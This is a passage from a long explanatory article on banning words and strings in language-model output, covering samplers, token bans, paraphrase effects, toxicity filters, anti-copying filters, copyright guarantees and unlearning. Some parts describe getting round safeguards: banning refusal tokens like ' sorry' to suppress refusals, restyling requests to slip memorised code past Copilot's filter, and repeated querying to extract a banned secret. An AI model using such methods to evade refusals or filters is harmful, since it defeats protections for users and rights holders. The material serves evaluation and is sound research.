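4. If the model now spells the same word with other tokens, the program finds it again and repeats the process.

The program could block "atonic" in the second step, but "cat" would already be in the text and the model would have to continue from it. Going back to before "cat" lets the model choose a different word. The model can still use "cat" elsewhere in the text.

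Programs differ in what they count as a match. Paech and colleagues' version ignores capitalization and matches whole words, so a ban on "cat" doesn't affect "cation", but a ban on "catatonic" also misses "catatonically". Candussio and colleagues also tested a backtracking version, but theirs compares word stems, so it catches inflected forms too.

### Eight thousand phrases at once

Paech and colleagues wanted to remove what they call slop, the words and phrases that models use far more often than people do. In stories by Gemma-3-12b, the name "Elara" appeared about 85,000 times as often as in human writing. They compiled lists of 2,000, 4,000 and 8,000 such patterns and had the model answer 1,000 writing prompts under each method. GPT-5 scored the texts for spelling, coherence, repetition and overall quality. Without a ban, Gemma scored 67.8 out of 100.

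The sampler removed every listed pattern at all three list sizes, and the quality score rose slightly. Token bans with a bias of −100 made the writing much worse, and with 8,000 patterns the score fell to 28. The texts were repetitive, misspelt and often incoherent.

The difference arises partly because half of the entries in the 2,000-pattern list were phrases of two or three words. A token ban blocks the first token of each phrase, so to stop "heart hammered ribs" it must remove "heart" from the entire story. The sampler acts only after the whole phrase has appeared.

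The sampler slows generation because the model has to rewrite text every time the program goes back. Output per second fell by 69% with 1,000 patterns and by 96% with 8,000. Paech and colleagues call these worst-case figures, since few people need such long lists and a better implementation could avoid part of the loss.

#### Training the model to avoid the phrases

To avoid the slowdown, they also developed Final Token Preference Optimization (FTPO), which trains the model to avoid the patterns. Each time the sampler goes back, it produces a training example. The example contains the text up to that position, the first token of the banned string (such as "Elara" after "Once upon a time, Princess"), and good alternatives such as "Nadia" and "Freya".

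Training raises the logit y_c of each alternative c until it exceeds the logit y_r of the rejected token r by a margin m. With Δ = y_c − y_r, each alternative contributes

w · log(1 + exp(m − Δ)), where w = (m − Δ)/m, limited to the range from 0 to 1.

The loss is the sum of these terms divided by the sum of the weights w. An alternative whose lead has reached m gets a weight of zero, so training stops increasing that lead. Additional terms penalise any movement of the logits from their original values, strictly for all other tokens and more loosely for the rejected token and its alternatives.

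Paech and colleagues compared FTPO with direct preference optimization (DPO), a common way of training a model on pairs of preferred and rejected outputs.

| Patterns on the list | Removed by FTPO | Quality with FTPO | Removed by DPO | Quality with DPO |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2,000 | 92% | 68.9 | 82% | 63.0 |
| 4,000 | 90% | 67.3 | 81% | 58.2 |
| 8,000 | 83% | 67.5 | 81% | 54.6 |

FTPO kept the quality score near the original but left between 8% and 17% of the unwanted patterns in place. In a separate test with the margin's cut-off effectively switched off, it removed 98% of the patterns, but the quality score fell to about 20 and the model ended up repeating single words.

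FTPO can make "Elara" less likely after "Princess" without lowering its score by the same amount everywhere, as a fixed logit bias would, because the training can change the hidden states as well as the output layer. In Gemma, the researchers trained the last five layers and the output layer. For Llama-3.3-70B, which deteriorated more easily, they trained only the output layer and removed just 66% of a list of 1,000 patterns. The two models differ in too many ways to attribute that result to the choice of layers alone.

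### Why soft bans let some strings through

The sampler has a strength setting s between 0 and 1. When it backtracks, it multiplies the probability of the string's first token by 10^(−10s). At s = 1 the factor is one ten-billionth, which Paech and colleagues treat as a hard ban. Lower values give a soft ban, which allows the string when the model has no good alternative.

In the paper's example, a user asks for an essay on tapestry weaving when "tapestry" is on the ban list. After "The art of", the model gives "Tapestry" a probability of 0.99 and the runner-up, "Mural", 0.0005. With s = 0.2, the probability of "Tapestry" falls to 0.99 × 10⁻² = 0.0099. To keep out incoherent choices, the sampler also discards any token with less than a tenth of the leading token's probability. "Mural" has only about a twentieth, so "Tapestry" is the only candidate left and the sampler picks it again. The program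 then ignores the violation at that position, since it would otherwise keep backtracking forever.

With s = 0.4 in the same example, the probability of "Tapestry" drops to 0.000099 and "Mural" becomes the most likely choice. But "Tapestry" still has a fifth of the probability of "Mural", so the model can still pick it, and does about one time in six. At s = 0.5 it falls below the cut-off. In their tests, a strength of 0.4 removed about 90% of the listed patterns from ordinary writing and still let the model use them freely when a prompt explicitly asked for them. Soft bans suit a developer who dislikes a cliché, but they can't guarantee that a string will never appear.

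### What a hard string ban can guarantee

*ChopChop* (2025) calls a method of restricting a model's output "sound" if every text it produces obeys the rule. A string ban can be sound, but the program needs a fallback for when it finds no permitted continuation. In the settings that Paech and colleagues used for their 2,000-pattern list, the sampler may leave a banned string in place if it finds no coherent alternative, whereas a sound version would end the text or withhold it. Their 100% is therefore a measured result, and a different prompt could still produce a banned string.

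When Candussio and colleagues ran gpt-oss-20b with the version that goes back and let the model reason first, 1% of the descriptions (about two of the 194) still contained a forbidden word. A developer who shows users the model's reasoning as well as its answer has to apply the ban to both.

A program can keep specific strings out completely, whichever tokens the model uses, if it checks all the text that users see and never makes an exception. But it blocks only the exact strings on its list, so a ban on "catatonic" still allows "catatonia", a misspelling, or a description of a patient who has stopped moving and speaking, unless the developer adds those exact strings too.

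## What does a model write when a word is blocked?

When a ban keeps a word out, the model still has to write something in its place. What it writes falls into five groups:

- a respelling, such as "twp" for "two"
- another inflected form, such as "meant" for "mean"
- a synonym or paraphrase, such as "saucepan" for "pot"
- a wrong answer
- broken text, such as a phrase that repeats until the program cuts it off

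A reader can still recover the content if the model writes a respelling, an inflected form or a paraphrase of the blocked word, but usually not if it writes a wrong answer or broken text. Blocking a token doesn't change the order in which the model ranks the others, so what it writes instead depends largely on which tokens ranked next highest.

### Small demonstrations

Individual prompts tried by hand show what can happen, but not how often. With "two" banned, GPT-4 said that humans have "too", "to" or "twp" hands, while GPT-3.5 said they have four. Readers would still understand the number from GPT-4's answers, but GPT-3.5's answer is false.

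In *[Reproducible] gpt-3.5-turbo logit_bias -100 not functioning*, a thread on OpenAI's developer forum, a user wanted to stop GPT-3.5 Turbo from giving its stock refusal, which starts with "I'm sorry". The test prompt asked for somebody's phone number. When the user banned " sorry", including the leading space, the reply began "I'm afraid I cannot provide you with a phone number". The user noted that the model was still refusing, just in different words. Kamijo, Rottenstreich and colleagues (2026), in *Decoding-Level Taboo*, propose blocking refusal words as a test of safety training. If the model then produces the harmful content, its refusal was little more than habitual wording.

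In *Can We Detect When Logit Bias Affects Output?*, another forum thread, a ban on "Engine" changed GPT-4o mini's title "Whispers of the Engine Guru" to "Whispers of the Wrench Wizard". "Guru" was not banned, but it changed to "Wizard" after the model wrote "Wrench" instead of "Engine".

The soup example is hypothetical, but an earlier version of OpenAI's help page gives an actual output, in which the change was much larger. With "time" banned, GPT-3.5 Turbo continued "Once upon a" with "midnight dreary". The text is still fluent, but it is now the opening of Edgar Allan Poe's poem "The Raven" instead of a fairy tale.

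### The same word with a different ending

Jon, Variš and colleagues (2023), in *Negative Lexical Constraints in Neural Machine Translation*, measured how often forbidden words come back in another form. Their models translated from English into Czech, where nouns, adjectives and verbs take many endings. They first let a model translate news texts freely, then forbade every word in its translation that was missing from a human reference translation and had it translate the texts again.

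In one version of the experiment, they added the forbidden words to the end of the English sentence and trained the model to avoid them. Of the forbidden words, 9% still appeared in exactly the same form. When the researchers reduced all words to their dictionary forms before comparing, the share rose to 34%. About a quarter of the forbidden words had therefore returned in a different form, which a search for the exact strings would miss. (The tool that finds dictionary forms makes some mistakes, so these figures are approximate.)

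One example is a sentence in which Michael Jackson's former bodyguard claims that the late singer cultivated some of his eccentricities to rile up the media. The forbidden list included the Czech words for "bodyguard", "claimed", "cultivated", "intention", "infuriate" and "media". The second translation has good synonyms for "bodyguard", "intention" and "media". It puts the past-tense verbs "tvrdil" and "pěstoval" in the present, as "tvrdí" and "pěstuje", so it wrongly describes the late singer's behavior as current. The forbidden word for "infuriate" is unchanged.

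The model also respelled forbidden words, though Jon and colleagues give only examples. It replaced "diskusi" (discussion) with "diskuzi", an alternative spelling. In another sentence it put a quotation mark directly before a forbidden word. This changed how the word split into tokens, so it no longer matched the forbidden sequence.

To stop the inflected forms, the researchers trained another model with word stems as the forbidden items. This model did worse at removing words, since matches in any form, the measure that matters here, rose from 34% to 39%. Translation quality also fell slightly. The researchers report partial success because the gap between exact matches and matches in any form shrank from 25 to 17 percentage points, but it shrank because exact matches rose from 9% to 22%.

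These models had learned to avoid the words but could still write them. A hard token ban would have blocked the exact repeats, but not unlisted forms such as "pěstuje".

### Synonyms and what they cost

Paraphrase is such a dependable result of banning words that researchers have used bans to produce it. Hu, Rudinger and colleagues (2019), in *ParaBank*, built a collection of English paraphrases for 79.5 million sentences this way. They took pairs of Czech and English sentences, had a model translate the Czech into English, and often forbade words that appeared in the existing English version. Some of their results were:

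| Original | Forbidden | Result |
|---|---|---|
| How often do earthquakes occur? | occur | How often are earthquakes happening? |
| This myth involves three misconceptions. | misconceptions | This myth has three false ideas. |
| It didn't mean anything, okay? | okay, mean, means, meaning, meant | It was nothing, all right? |

The last example also blocks the inflected forms of "mean", which Hu and colleagues did in some versions to discourage trivial paraphrases. With those forms blocked, the model restructured the sentence.

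People then rated how close each result's meaning was to the original's, from 0 to 100. Translations made with no words forbidden scored 79.6 on average. Forbidding one fairly common word lowered the score to 76.1, and forbidding three lowered it to 66.7. The share of sentences that were both grammatical and meaningful fell from 82% to 77% and then to 66%. But forbidding the original's first three words only at the start of the sentence lowered similarity by about one point and did not reduce fluency, presumably because most sentences can start in several ways.

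Even good paraphrases can shift the meaning a little. When Hu and colleagues forbade "for" and "to" in "I told her I was proud to work for them", the model wrote that the speaker was "really proud of working with them", which doesn't necessarily mean the speaker worked for them.

ParaBank favours paraphrase because the model always has the Czech sentence, which determines what the English has to mean. A model continuing "Once upon a" has no source sentence to constrain what it writes in this way. The experiment still shows that a model can express a blocked word's meaning if the rest of the input calls for it.

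#### Forbidding nearly every word

Jon and colleagues pushed this much further. They took 50 English sentences, translated them into Czech, and then forbade nearly every word of the translation except very common ones. They compared two ways of enforcing the list while the model writes:

- A score penalty subtracts a fixed amount from the log probability of a token that would complete a forbidden word.
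- A beam filter works with beam search, which develops several candidate translations at once. It discards a candidate that completes a forbidden word, unless the model gave the word a probability above a chosen threshold.

The researchers measured quality with BLEU, which counts the word sequences that a translation shares with human translations. BLEU normally penalizes paraphrases, but the researchers had up to 1,000 human translations of each sentence for comparison, so an unusual wording had a fair chance of matching one.

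Without a ban, BLEU was 46.5. A penalty of 0.5 left 73% of the forbidden words in place and lowered BLEU only to 46.0. A penalty of 3 left 30% of the words and lowered BLEU to 26.8. (A penalty of 3 divides a word's odds by only about 20, so it is far milder than OpenAI's −100.) A beam filter that left about the same share of words in place scored somewhat better, at 33.9. At its strictest setting, the filter left 9% of the words and BLEU fell to 8.7. COMET, a trained quality scorer that depends less on exact wording, also fell, from 0.60 to 0.06.

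The model could replace some of the words with almost no loss of quality, but replacing nearly all of them ruined the translation. When the researchers blocked only words absent from the human translations, the strictest filter raised BLEU to 49.4. Using the human translations to choose the words partly guarantees that gain, and COMET fell slightly, but filtering clearly doesn't have to cause the drop to 8.7.

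Some words have no good substitute. Jon and colleagues' model kept the Czech word for "two-thirds" in "two-thirds majority" although it was on the list. In a sentence about India, the model replaced the word for "detention" in "detention camps" with "zajateckých", which looks like a synonym but wrongly makes them prisoner-of-war camps.

#### Paraphrase in newer models

In the Taboo experiment by Candussio and colleagues, Gemma and GPT-OSS switched out of Italian in about 6% of the descriptions they wrote under a ban, which is another way to avoid a word and keep its meaning. In *The Attentional White Bear Effect in Transformer Language Models* (2026), models that were only instructed not to mention a concept mostly avoided the word, but their texts were still closer in meaning to it than texts written without the concept in the prompt. The effect is small (0.23 standard deviations) and comes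 from an instruction, which itself brings up the subject, so it is weak evidence about token bans.

### When the preferred word is never available

Kamijo and colleagues tested how a model's answers change when a program blocks the most probable token at the start of each new word and takes the next most probable one. The model then finishes the word without restriction. In harsher versions, the program blocks the top two, four or eight tokens. Unlike a ban on a fixed word, this method affects nearly every word, and a blocked token can appear later in the text.

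The researchers looked only at questions that a model had answered correctly without interference, and counted how many it still got right. The results for GSM8K, the school mathematics problems, were:

| Model | Top token blocked, before instruction training | Top token blocked, after it | Top eight blocked, after it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 14% | 16% | about 5% |
| OLMo-2-7B | 15% | 45% | 16% |
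| Qwen2.5-7B | 8% | 48% | 30% |
| Gemma-3-12B | 25% | 90% | 51% |
| Qwen2.5-32B | 59% | 93% | 74% |

Instruction training is further training that turns a raw text predictor into an assistant. Larger models with this training were usually much better at reaching the answer another way. All of them are open-weight models from 2024 and 2025, so the strongest models of late 2026 can probably do even better. The test may also be easier than it looks, because the program can miss numerals and every GSM8K answer is a number.

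Blocking words hurt performance least on general-knowledge questions overall. Kamijo and colleagues attribute this to the many ways ordinary language can say the same thing. That explanation seems incomplete, because trivia answers are often names, which have few synonyms. Their scoring ignores capitalization, as is standard, and their program does not block the later pieces of a word. If it blocks " Paris" and the model writes " paris" in two pieces, as GPT-3 did, the answer still counts as correct. Some of the answers scored as correct may therefore be respellings of blocked words.

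#### How the answers go wrong

Multiple-choice questions show most clearly that a ban can cause a wrong answer without removing any knowledge. The model has to answer with a single letter, so blocking its first choice forces it to pick another, and accuracy falls towards chance at every model size. The results are even worse for code, because Python has no synonyms for keywords such as "def" and "return". Nearly every model failed every programming problem, and the best model solved only one of the 102 problems it had previously solved.

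Kamijo and colleagues also read Llama-3.1-8B's answers to the 64 mathematics problems it had solved before but failed once they blocked the top token. The model usually gave no final answer or repeated a short fragment until it reached the length limit. It less often gave a confident wrong number. In one problem, it had to average the eating times of a cat and a dog, 30 and 20 minutes. It had correctly answered 25 before, but with its preferred tokens blocked, it kept repeating the same two steps, dividing 60 by 2 and then 30 by 2. In another, it listed ways to write 216 as a sum without stopping.

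Blocking tokens in the middle of words did far more damage than blocking them at the start. It reduced accuracy on the mathematics problems to between 1% and 5% in all four model families, because a model that has written half a word usually has only one sensible way to finish it. This helps explain why Gemma wrote misspelt and repetitive stories when Paech and colleagues banned thousands of tokens, some of which are pieces of other words.

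### Word filters against toxic text

People who ban swear words usually want to prevent insults and hatred, of which swear words are only the most visible part. In *RealToxicityPrompts*, Gehman, Gururangan and colleagues (2020) tested how well a word filter does this. They gave GPT-2 the first halves of 100,000 sentences from the web and generated 25 short continuations of each. Perspective API, an automatic scorer, estimated the probability that a reader would find each continuation toxic. The table gives the share of prompts for which at least one continuation scored 0.5 or more.

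| Method | After toxic prompts | After other prompts |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 unchanged | 88% | 48% |
| Word filter | 81% | 43% |
| Vocabulary shift | 80% | 39% |
| Further training on non-toxic text | 59% | 23% |
| PPLM | 49% | 17% |

The word filter gives zero probability to every word on a list of profanity and slurs. Vocabulary shift is a logit bias on the whole vocabulary that adds to each token's logit a fixed amount that depends on how strongly the token is associated with toxic text. PPLM changes the hidden states while the model writes, using a small classifier to find the direction that makes the text less toxic.

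The two methods that only adjust token scores by fixed amounts helped little. Further training, which changes the weights, and PPLM, which changes the hidden states, did much better, though neither came close to eliminating toxic continuations. PPLM's lead over further training is uncertain because the researchers drew only 10 PPLM continuations per prompt, which gave it fewer chances to produce a toxic one. They drew so few because PPLM took 14 seconds per continuation, compared with 0.2 for plain GPT-2.

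The filter's real effect may be even smaller than measured. Gehman and colleagues point out that toxicity scorers rely too heavily on particular words, including swear words and slurs. A filter removes those words, so the score can fall even if the sentence remains just as hostile. The scorers also overrate the toxicity of harmless sentences such as "I'm a gay man". When the researchers judged 100 GPT-2 texts themselves, they agreed with Perspective API on 80% of them.

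A later test found a much larger effect. In *Large Language Models Can Be Strong Self-Detoxifiers*, Ko, Chen and colleagues (2024) combined a filter of 403 words with their own method, SASA, which finds a boundary between toxic and non-toxic text in the model's hidden states and favours tokens that keep the text on the non-toxic side. They tested Llama-2-7B on prompts that had reliably led earlier models to produce toxic text. With SASA at its strongest setting, the most toxic of 25 continuations scored 0.43 on average. Adding the filter reduced this to 0.18 but raised perplexity, as measured by a larger model, from 7.2 to 19.7.

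Ko and colleagues read this rise in perplexity as a sign that the text may have become less coherent. That is plausible, but perplexity measures only how unexpected a text is, and a polite continuation of a prompt full of swearing is unexpected however well it's written. The fall in toxicity is also hard to interpret, because these prompts made swear words especially likely and the scorer is sensitive to them. Neither number measures how many of the filtered continuations were still insulting.

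The same study includes text that a simple list might miss. In one example, Llama-2 with SASA but without the filter wrote a swear word with asterisks in place of the middle letters. Ko and colleagues also note that people can express prejudice entirely in neutral words, which no list of banned words can stop.

### Is a wrong answer good enough?

Wrong answers can arguably count as successes. When Latitude suppressed the tokens for "Paris" and GPT-3 answered "France is a country", the capital's name stayed out of the reply. A company that has to keep a customer's name out of its chatbot's answers may not care whether the model still stores the name. Names are also better targets for bans than ordinary words because they have few synonyms. Once a ban covers a name's other spellings, the model has to describe the person, make something up or drift off topic.

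But this protection works only if the model fails to find another way to say the same thing, and better models fail less often. When "two" was banned, GPT-3.5 gave a wrong number, while GPT-4 conveyed the right one with a misspelling. In Kamijo and colleagues' test, the 32-billion-parameter Qwen model still solved 93% of the problems it had solved before. A developer who relies on a ban to cause wrong answers would have to retest it with every new model.

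Whether a ban protects a secret also depends on how often people can ask. Suppose a model with a banned word gives a wrong answer 90% of the time and a recognisable paraphrase the other 10%. If the attempts are independent, someone who asks ten times has a 65% chance of getting a paraphrase at least once (1 − 0.9¹⁰). Gehman and colleagues counted a prompt as a failure if any of its 25 continuations was toxic. Anyone protecting a secret should similarly count a ban as a failure if any attempt reveals the secret.

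The wrong answer can also mislead the user. Someone who asks how many hands humans have will notice that "four" is wrong, but someone who asks about a medicine's dose may not notice an error. A refusal would keep the content out of the reply without adding a false claim, but a developer can't request a refusal through a token ban.

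## Does blocking exact copies stop a model from reproducing memorised text?

It is hard to measure how much blocked content survives an ordinary word ban, because there is no fixed original to compare the new text with. With memorised text, a researcher can give the model the opening of a passage, ban exact copying, and compare what it writes with the real continuation. Hakimi and colleagues tested Output Vector Editing in this way. *Estimating near-verbatim extraction risk in language models with decoding-constrained beam search* (2026) describes the usual set-up, in which 50 tokens from the training data serve as the prompt and the next 50 as the target. Most studies count only exact matches.

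A match doesn't always prove that the model memorised the passage. A model can continue "293. 294. 295." correctly without having seen that list. *Extractable Memorization From First Principles* (2026) therefore recommends comparing the passage with similar text from outside the training data. The passage counts as memorised only if the model gives it a higher probability than predictability alone would explain.

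### How MemFree decoding works

Ippolito, Tramèr and colleagues (2022), in *Preventing Generation of Verbatim Memorization in Language Models Gives a False Sense of Privacy*, built a ban on copying called MemFree decoding. It blocks sequences of ten tokens (10-grams) that appear in the training data:

1. Before anyone uses the model, a program stores the 10-grams from the training data in a compact index called a Bloom filter.
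2. At each step of writing, the program takes the model's most probable next token and joins it to the nine tokens before it.
3. If the filter contains this 10-gram, the program sets the token's probability to zero and tries the next most probable token.
4. The first token that passes goes into the text, and the model continues from there.

MemFree bans a token only where it would complete a stored 10-gram, so the model can still use that token elsewhere. Unlike the sampler that Paech and colleagues built, MemFree never backtracks, so when it blocks the tenth token of a copied sequence, the first nine stay in the text.

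A Bloom filter is a long row of bits that all start at 0. To store a 10-gram, the program computes several positions from it (seven here) and sets those bits to 1. To look one up, it checks whether all seven bits are 1. The filter never misses a stored 10-gram, but it sometimes reports one that isn't there because other entries have set the same bits. For a false-alarm rate f, it needs −ln f / (ln 2)² bits per entry, which is just under 10 bits at a rate of 1%. Ippolito and colleagues stored only the 10-grams that occur at least ten times in the Pile, a public collection of about 800 gigabytes of text, because models mostly memorise repeated text. Their filter took up 1.6 gigabytes.

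### How much of the original survives

MemFree works very well as a ban on exact copies. The experiments used GPT-Neo, a family of open models trained on the Pile, at four sizes from 125 million to 6 billion parameters. The model received the first 50 tokens of each of 30,000 Pile strings and wrote 50 more. Without the ban, the largest model reproduced more than 12,000 of the continuations exactly. With the ban, it reproduced four, all of which occur fewer than ten times in the Pile and so were not in the filter.

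The researchers also measured similarity to the original with BLEU, here on a scale from 0 to 1. For two texts of equal length it is

BLEU = (p₁ · p₂ · p₃ · p₄)^(1/4),

where pₙ is the share of n-word sequences in the new text that also occur in the original. Without the ban, larger models wrote continuations that were more similar to the original. The ban lowered similarity substantially, most of all for passages that occur often in the Pile, and kept average BLEU near 0.6 at every model size.

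A BLEU score of 0.6 still indicates a lot of copying. If a model copies a long text but changes every tenth word, p₁ to p₄ are 0.9, 0.8, 0.7 and 0.6, and BLEU is 0.74. MemFree's average is only a little lower. In most of the 6,000 continuations from the largest model that the researchers examined, the program changed fewer than five of the 50 tokens.

Ippolito and colleagues call a close but inexact copy "approximate memorisation", and they count a continuation as approximately memorised if its BLEU score is above 0.75. They chose the threshold by reading examples, and warn that it may count too many cases or too few. Even when exact copies were not blocked, including near-copies up to doubled the number of passages counted as memorised.

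MemFree's substitutions resemble those that models make under word bans. When MemFree blocked "Wildlife" in the name of the California Department of Fish and Wildlife, GPT-Neo wrote "Wildife". Elsewhere the model changed "claim" to "claims", "Quarter" to "quarter" and "said" to "answered". In 0.16% of cases, the ban made the text more similar to the original, raising its BLEU score by more than 0.1.

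However, some of the closest copies are weak evidence of memorisation. In a random sample of the filtered continuations that scored above 0.9, most were repetitive text or lists of numbers. In one, the model counted from 293 towards 312 and made a few mistakes where the program had blocked the right digit. A model could write that list without having memorised it.

Blocking shorter sequences would catch more near-copies, but a limit of ten tokens already blocks some ordinary phrases, such as "The quick brown fox jumped over the lazy dog". In a set of summaries of US bills, 89% of the reference summaries contained at least one blocked 10-gram, such as part of the name of a law. The problem is worse in other languages because GPT-Neo's tokenizer splits their words into more pieces, so ten tokens may be only a few words. In a Russian test set, nearly every reference text contained a blocked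 sequence.

### Copilot's filter

GitHub Copilot, an assistant that completes programmers' code, has had an optional filter against copying since June 2022. GitHub's *Preview* (2022) describes it as blocking suggestions of 150 or more characters that match public code, ignoring whitespace.

Ippolito and colleagues turned the filter on and gave Copilot ordinary prompts, taken from texts that occur many times in the Pile. Copilot still suggested near-copies. In one, it continued a standard notice for the GNU General Public License but wrote "redistribut" for "redistribute" and put "as" and "or" in capitals. Another differed in little besides spacing, which the filter was supposed to ignore. The researchers suspect that Copilot had replaced tabs with spaces. Requests that changed the style of the text also got memorised code past the filter.

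These individual examples don't show how often the filter failed, and the researchers couldn't inspect how it worked. Copying the licence notice did no harm, since anyone may copy one, but a filter that misses a misspelt licence could also miss a slightly altered copy of protected code.

GitHub now says that Copilot compares each suggestion and about 150 characters of surrounding code with an index of all public repositories on its site, and that it typically finds matches for less than 1% of suggestions. This figure may leave out altered copies that the comparison doesn't detect. In products that can't block matches, GitHub shows users references to the similar code so they can check where it came from.

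### Copying a story without its sentences

A model can also copy a novel's plot and characters without repeating any of its sentences. US courts have long treated this as possible infringement. *CopyBench* (Chen, Asai and colleagues, 2024) tested whether methods for preventing literal copying also prevent this kind.

For literal copying, they gave models 200 words from a novel and compared the output with the next 50 words. An output counted as a copy if its score for shared words in the same order was above 0.8, so near-copies counted too. For non-literal copying, they asked models to write an original story from an opening based on an event in one of 118 novels. A story counted as copying events if it contained more than five of about twenty events from the novel, and as copying characters if it named more than three of the novel's characters who were not in the prompt. They also asked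 factual questions about some of the books.

The table shows the percentage of Llama3-70B's outputs that counted as copies and the model's score out of 100 on the factual questions. Llama3-70B is an open-weight model from Meta.

| | Literal copying | Events | Characters | Factual questions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unchanged model | 10.5 | 6.9 | 15.6 | 40.0 |
| Prompt telling it not to copy | 11.0 | 5.9 | 15.0 | 39.9 |
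| MemFree | 0.6 | 7.2 | 15.5 | 40.0 |
| Instruction-trained version | 0.2 | 1.2 | 4.2 | 30.2 |

MemFree removed 94% of the literal copying but left the copying of events and characters about as common as before. This is the clearest evidence that banning a passage's wording need not stop a model from reproducing its content. The answers to the factual questions are weaker evidence because they average fewer than three words, so a ban on longer sequences would rarely affect them.

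The event figures are rougher than the others because they come from an automatic classifier. When people checked a sample, about a third of the events it had reported weren't in the stories. Character names are much easier to match, and the result for them is the same.

Further training of the whole model reduced all three kinds of copying, but the instruction-trained version also did worse on the factual questions. Chen and colleagues can't say what caused the reduction because Meta hasn't published the training data. Such training doesn't always help. GPT-4 Turbo copied text literally less often than GPT-3.5 Turbo (0.4% against 2.0%) but copied fictional characters more often (4.5% against 1.4%).

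### What copyright guarantees cover

BloomScrub, introduced in *Certified Mitigation of Worst-Case LLM Copyright Infringement* (Zhang, Yu et al., 2025), formally guarantees that an answer contains no exact quotation above a chosen length from a given collection of texts. After the model finishes its answer, BloomScrub finds copied passages with a Bloom filter and uses a second model to rewrite them. If a long quotation remains after several rounds, the system refuses to answer.

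Zhang and colleagues tested BloomScrub on a Llama model that they had trained on 28,000 *New York Times* articles. About a fifth of the model's unfiltered answers contained quotations of more than 100 characters, and BloomScrub removed all of these quotations. Quotations of more than 50 characters remained in 10.9% of answers, but allowing refusals reduced this to zero. Many of the remaining quotations contained long names, such as "the Fundamentalist Church of Jesus Christ of Latter-day Saints". The model answered questions about the articles almost as well as before, which was the aim, since copyright doesn't protect facts. The researchers say that guaranteeing protection against non-literal copying is still an open problem.

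Other methods combine two models. *Strong Copyright Protection for Language Models via Adaptive Model Fusion* (2024) introduced CP-Fuse, which keeps the text about equally likely under both models, so a passage that only one of them has memorised becomes unlikely. This protects a work only if just one of the models was trained on its text, and a famous novel that many websites quote could easily be in both training sets.

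#### Staying close to a safe model

He, Hayase and colleagues (2026), in *Anchored Decoding*, pair a powerful model that may have memorised protected text with a small "safe" model trained only on public-domain and openly licensed text. If r is the powerful model's distribution over the next token and s is the safe model's, the program draws from

p(i) ∝ s(i)^(1−w) · r(i)^w.

At each step, the program chooses the largest weight w between 0 and 1 that keeps the Kullback–Leibler divergence of p from s within an allowance. Where the two models' predictions match, it can use the powerful model unchanged. Where the powerful model gives nearly all its probability to a token that is unlikely under the safe model, as is typical of memorised text, the program lowers w to bring p closer to the safe model's predictions. Any unused allowance carries over to later steps.

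Anchored Decoding guarantees that the expected total divergence from a model that never had access to the protected work stays below a budget K over a whole text. Researchers call this guarantee near access-freeness. In principle, it restricts the copying of plots and characters as well as exact wording. In a small test with CopyBench's character measure, Anchored Decoding gave a better trade-off between fluency and copying than the three other methods tested.

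But the budget can be too large to rule out copying. One recommended setting allows 1.5 units of divergence per token for up to 200 tokens, so the budget, K, is 300. Suppose the safe model gives every token of a protected 100-token passage a probability of 5%. A model that wrote this passage every time would diverge from the safe model by 100 × ln 20, or just under 300, which is within the budget. Anchored Decoding is stricter in practice because the budget builds up gradually, and the program reduces it when a prompt looks memorised.

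The measured results are therefore more informative than the guarantee. With Llama 3.1 70B as the powerful model, Anchored Decoding closed at least 75% of the gap in copied wording between Llama and the safe model, and 53% of the claims in its biographies were correct. At the same level of protection, 37% of the claims in MemFree's biographies were correct. However, Anchored Decoding's protection depends heavily on the allowance per token. Given the opening of Donna Tartt's novel *The Goldfinch*, the system wrote a new continuation with an allowance of 10, but with 15 it began with the novel's exact words, as Llama alone had done.

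He, Hayase and colleagues state that their guarantee doesn't certify that a text is free of infringement, and that it depends on the safe model having seen no protected work. *Randomization Techniques to Mitigate the Risk of Copyright Infringement* (2024) similarly objects that near access-freeness in general requires someone to choose the safe model and defend that choice.

The guarantee also applies to each answer separately. *Blameless Users in a Clean Room* (2025) points out that it therefore doesn't cover what a person can put together from many answers. It also doesn't prevent copying when a single prompt already contains a work's ideas, because the safe model receives the same prompt and may develop those ideas in the same way.

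## Does unlearning remove a fact or only the wording it was trained on?

A filter against copying doesn't change a model's weights, so the model can still express the same content in other words. Unlearning does change the weights, so it could affect every way of expressing a fact. But a developer can train on only a limited set of texts and questions, and the forgetting may not carry over to others.

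### Four ways to train a model to forget

Suppose a developer wants a model to forget that Stephen King was born in 1947. Let x be the prompt "When was Stephen King born?", y the answer "1947" and r a refusal such as "I don't know". The model gives the answer a probability of π(y|x), and the original model gave it π₀(y|x). Each of the main methods changes the weights to make one of these quantities as small as possible, averaged over the forget set:

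- Gradient ascent: log π(y|x)
- Negative preference optimization (NPO): (2/β) log[1 + (π(y|x)/π₀(y|x))^β]
- Refusal tuning: −log π(r|x)
- Direct preference optimization (DPO) towards a refusal: −(1/β) log σ(β log[π(r|x)/π₀(r|x)] − β log[π(y|x)/π₀(y|x)]), where σ(t) = 1/(1 + e^(−t))

Here β is a positive constant. Gradient ascent and NPO make the answer less likely, refusal tuning makes the refusal more likely, and DPO does both. NPO is DPO without the refusal term, apart from a factor of two. Developers usually add a retain loss, which is the ordinary training objective on material the model should keep.

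Gradient ascent has no natural end point, because log π(y|x) can fall without limit. Yao, Xu and Liu (2023), in *Large Language Model Unlearning*, used it to train OPT-1.3B, a small model, not to give harmful answers. After about 200 batches, the loss on the harmful examples had passed 60, so the model assigned those texts almost no probability, but it still gave harmful answers. After about 1,000 batches, it replied to harmful prompts with only blank space, and in some cases it also wrote nonsense in reply to ordinary questions.

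Zhang, Lin and colleagues (2024), in *Negative Preference Optimization*, designed NPO to prevent this collapse. Its gradient is the gradient of gradient ascent multiplied by a weight,

W = 2π^β / (π^β + π₀^β),

which is 1 at the start and shrinks as the answer becomes less likely. With β = 0.1, a common setting, W is 0.67 once the answer is a thousand times less likely than before, and 0.18 once it is ten billion times less likely. Training therefore slows down on answers that the model has already stopped giving.

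TOFU is a benchmark that tests unlearning methods on 200 invented authors, with 20 questions about each. A model learns about all the authors, is made to forget some of them, and is then compared with a reference model retrained without those authors. When a tenth of the authors had to be forgotten, NPO with a retain loss was the only method tested that kept the model useful and also passed a statistical test of similarity to the reference. The test compares how strongly the two models favor right answers over wrong ones. Passing means the test found no clear difference in that one respect, which is weaker than showing that the facts are gone.

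### How the training acts on tokens

The probability of an answer is the product of the probabilities of its tokens, so

log π(y|x) = Σᵢ log π(yᵢ | x, y₁ … yᵢ₋₁).

Gradient ascent and NPO therefore lower the probability of particular tokens after particular openings. In effect, they store a context-dependent token ban in the model's weights. Yoon and colleagues class both methods as likelihood suppression.

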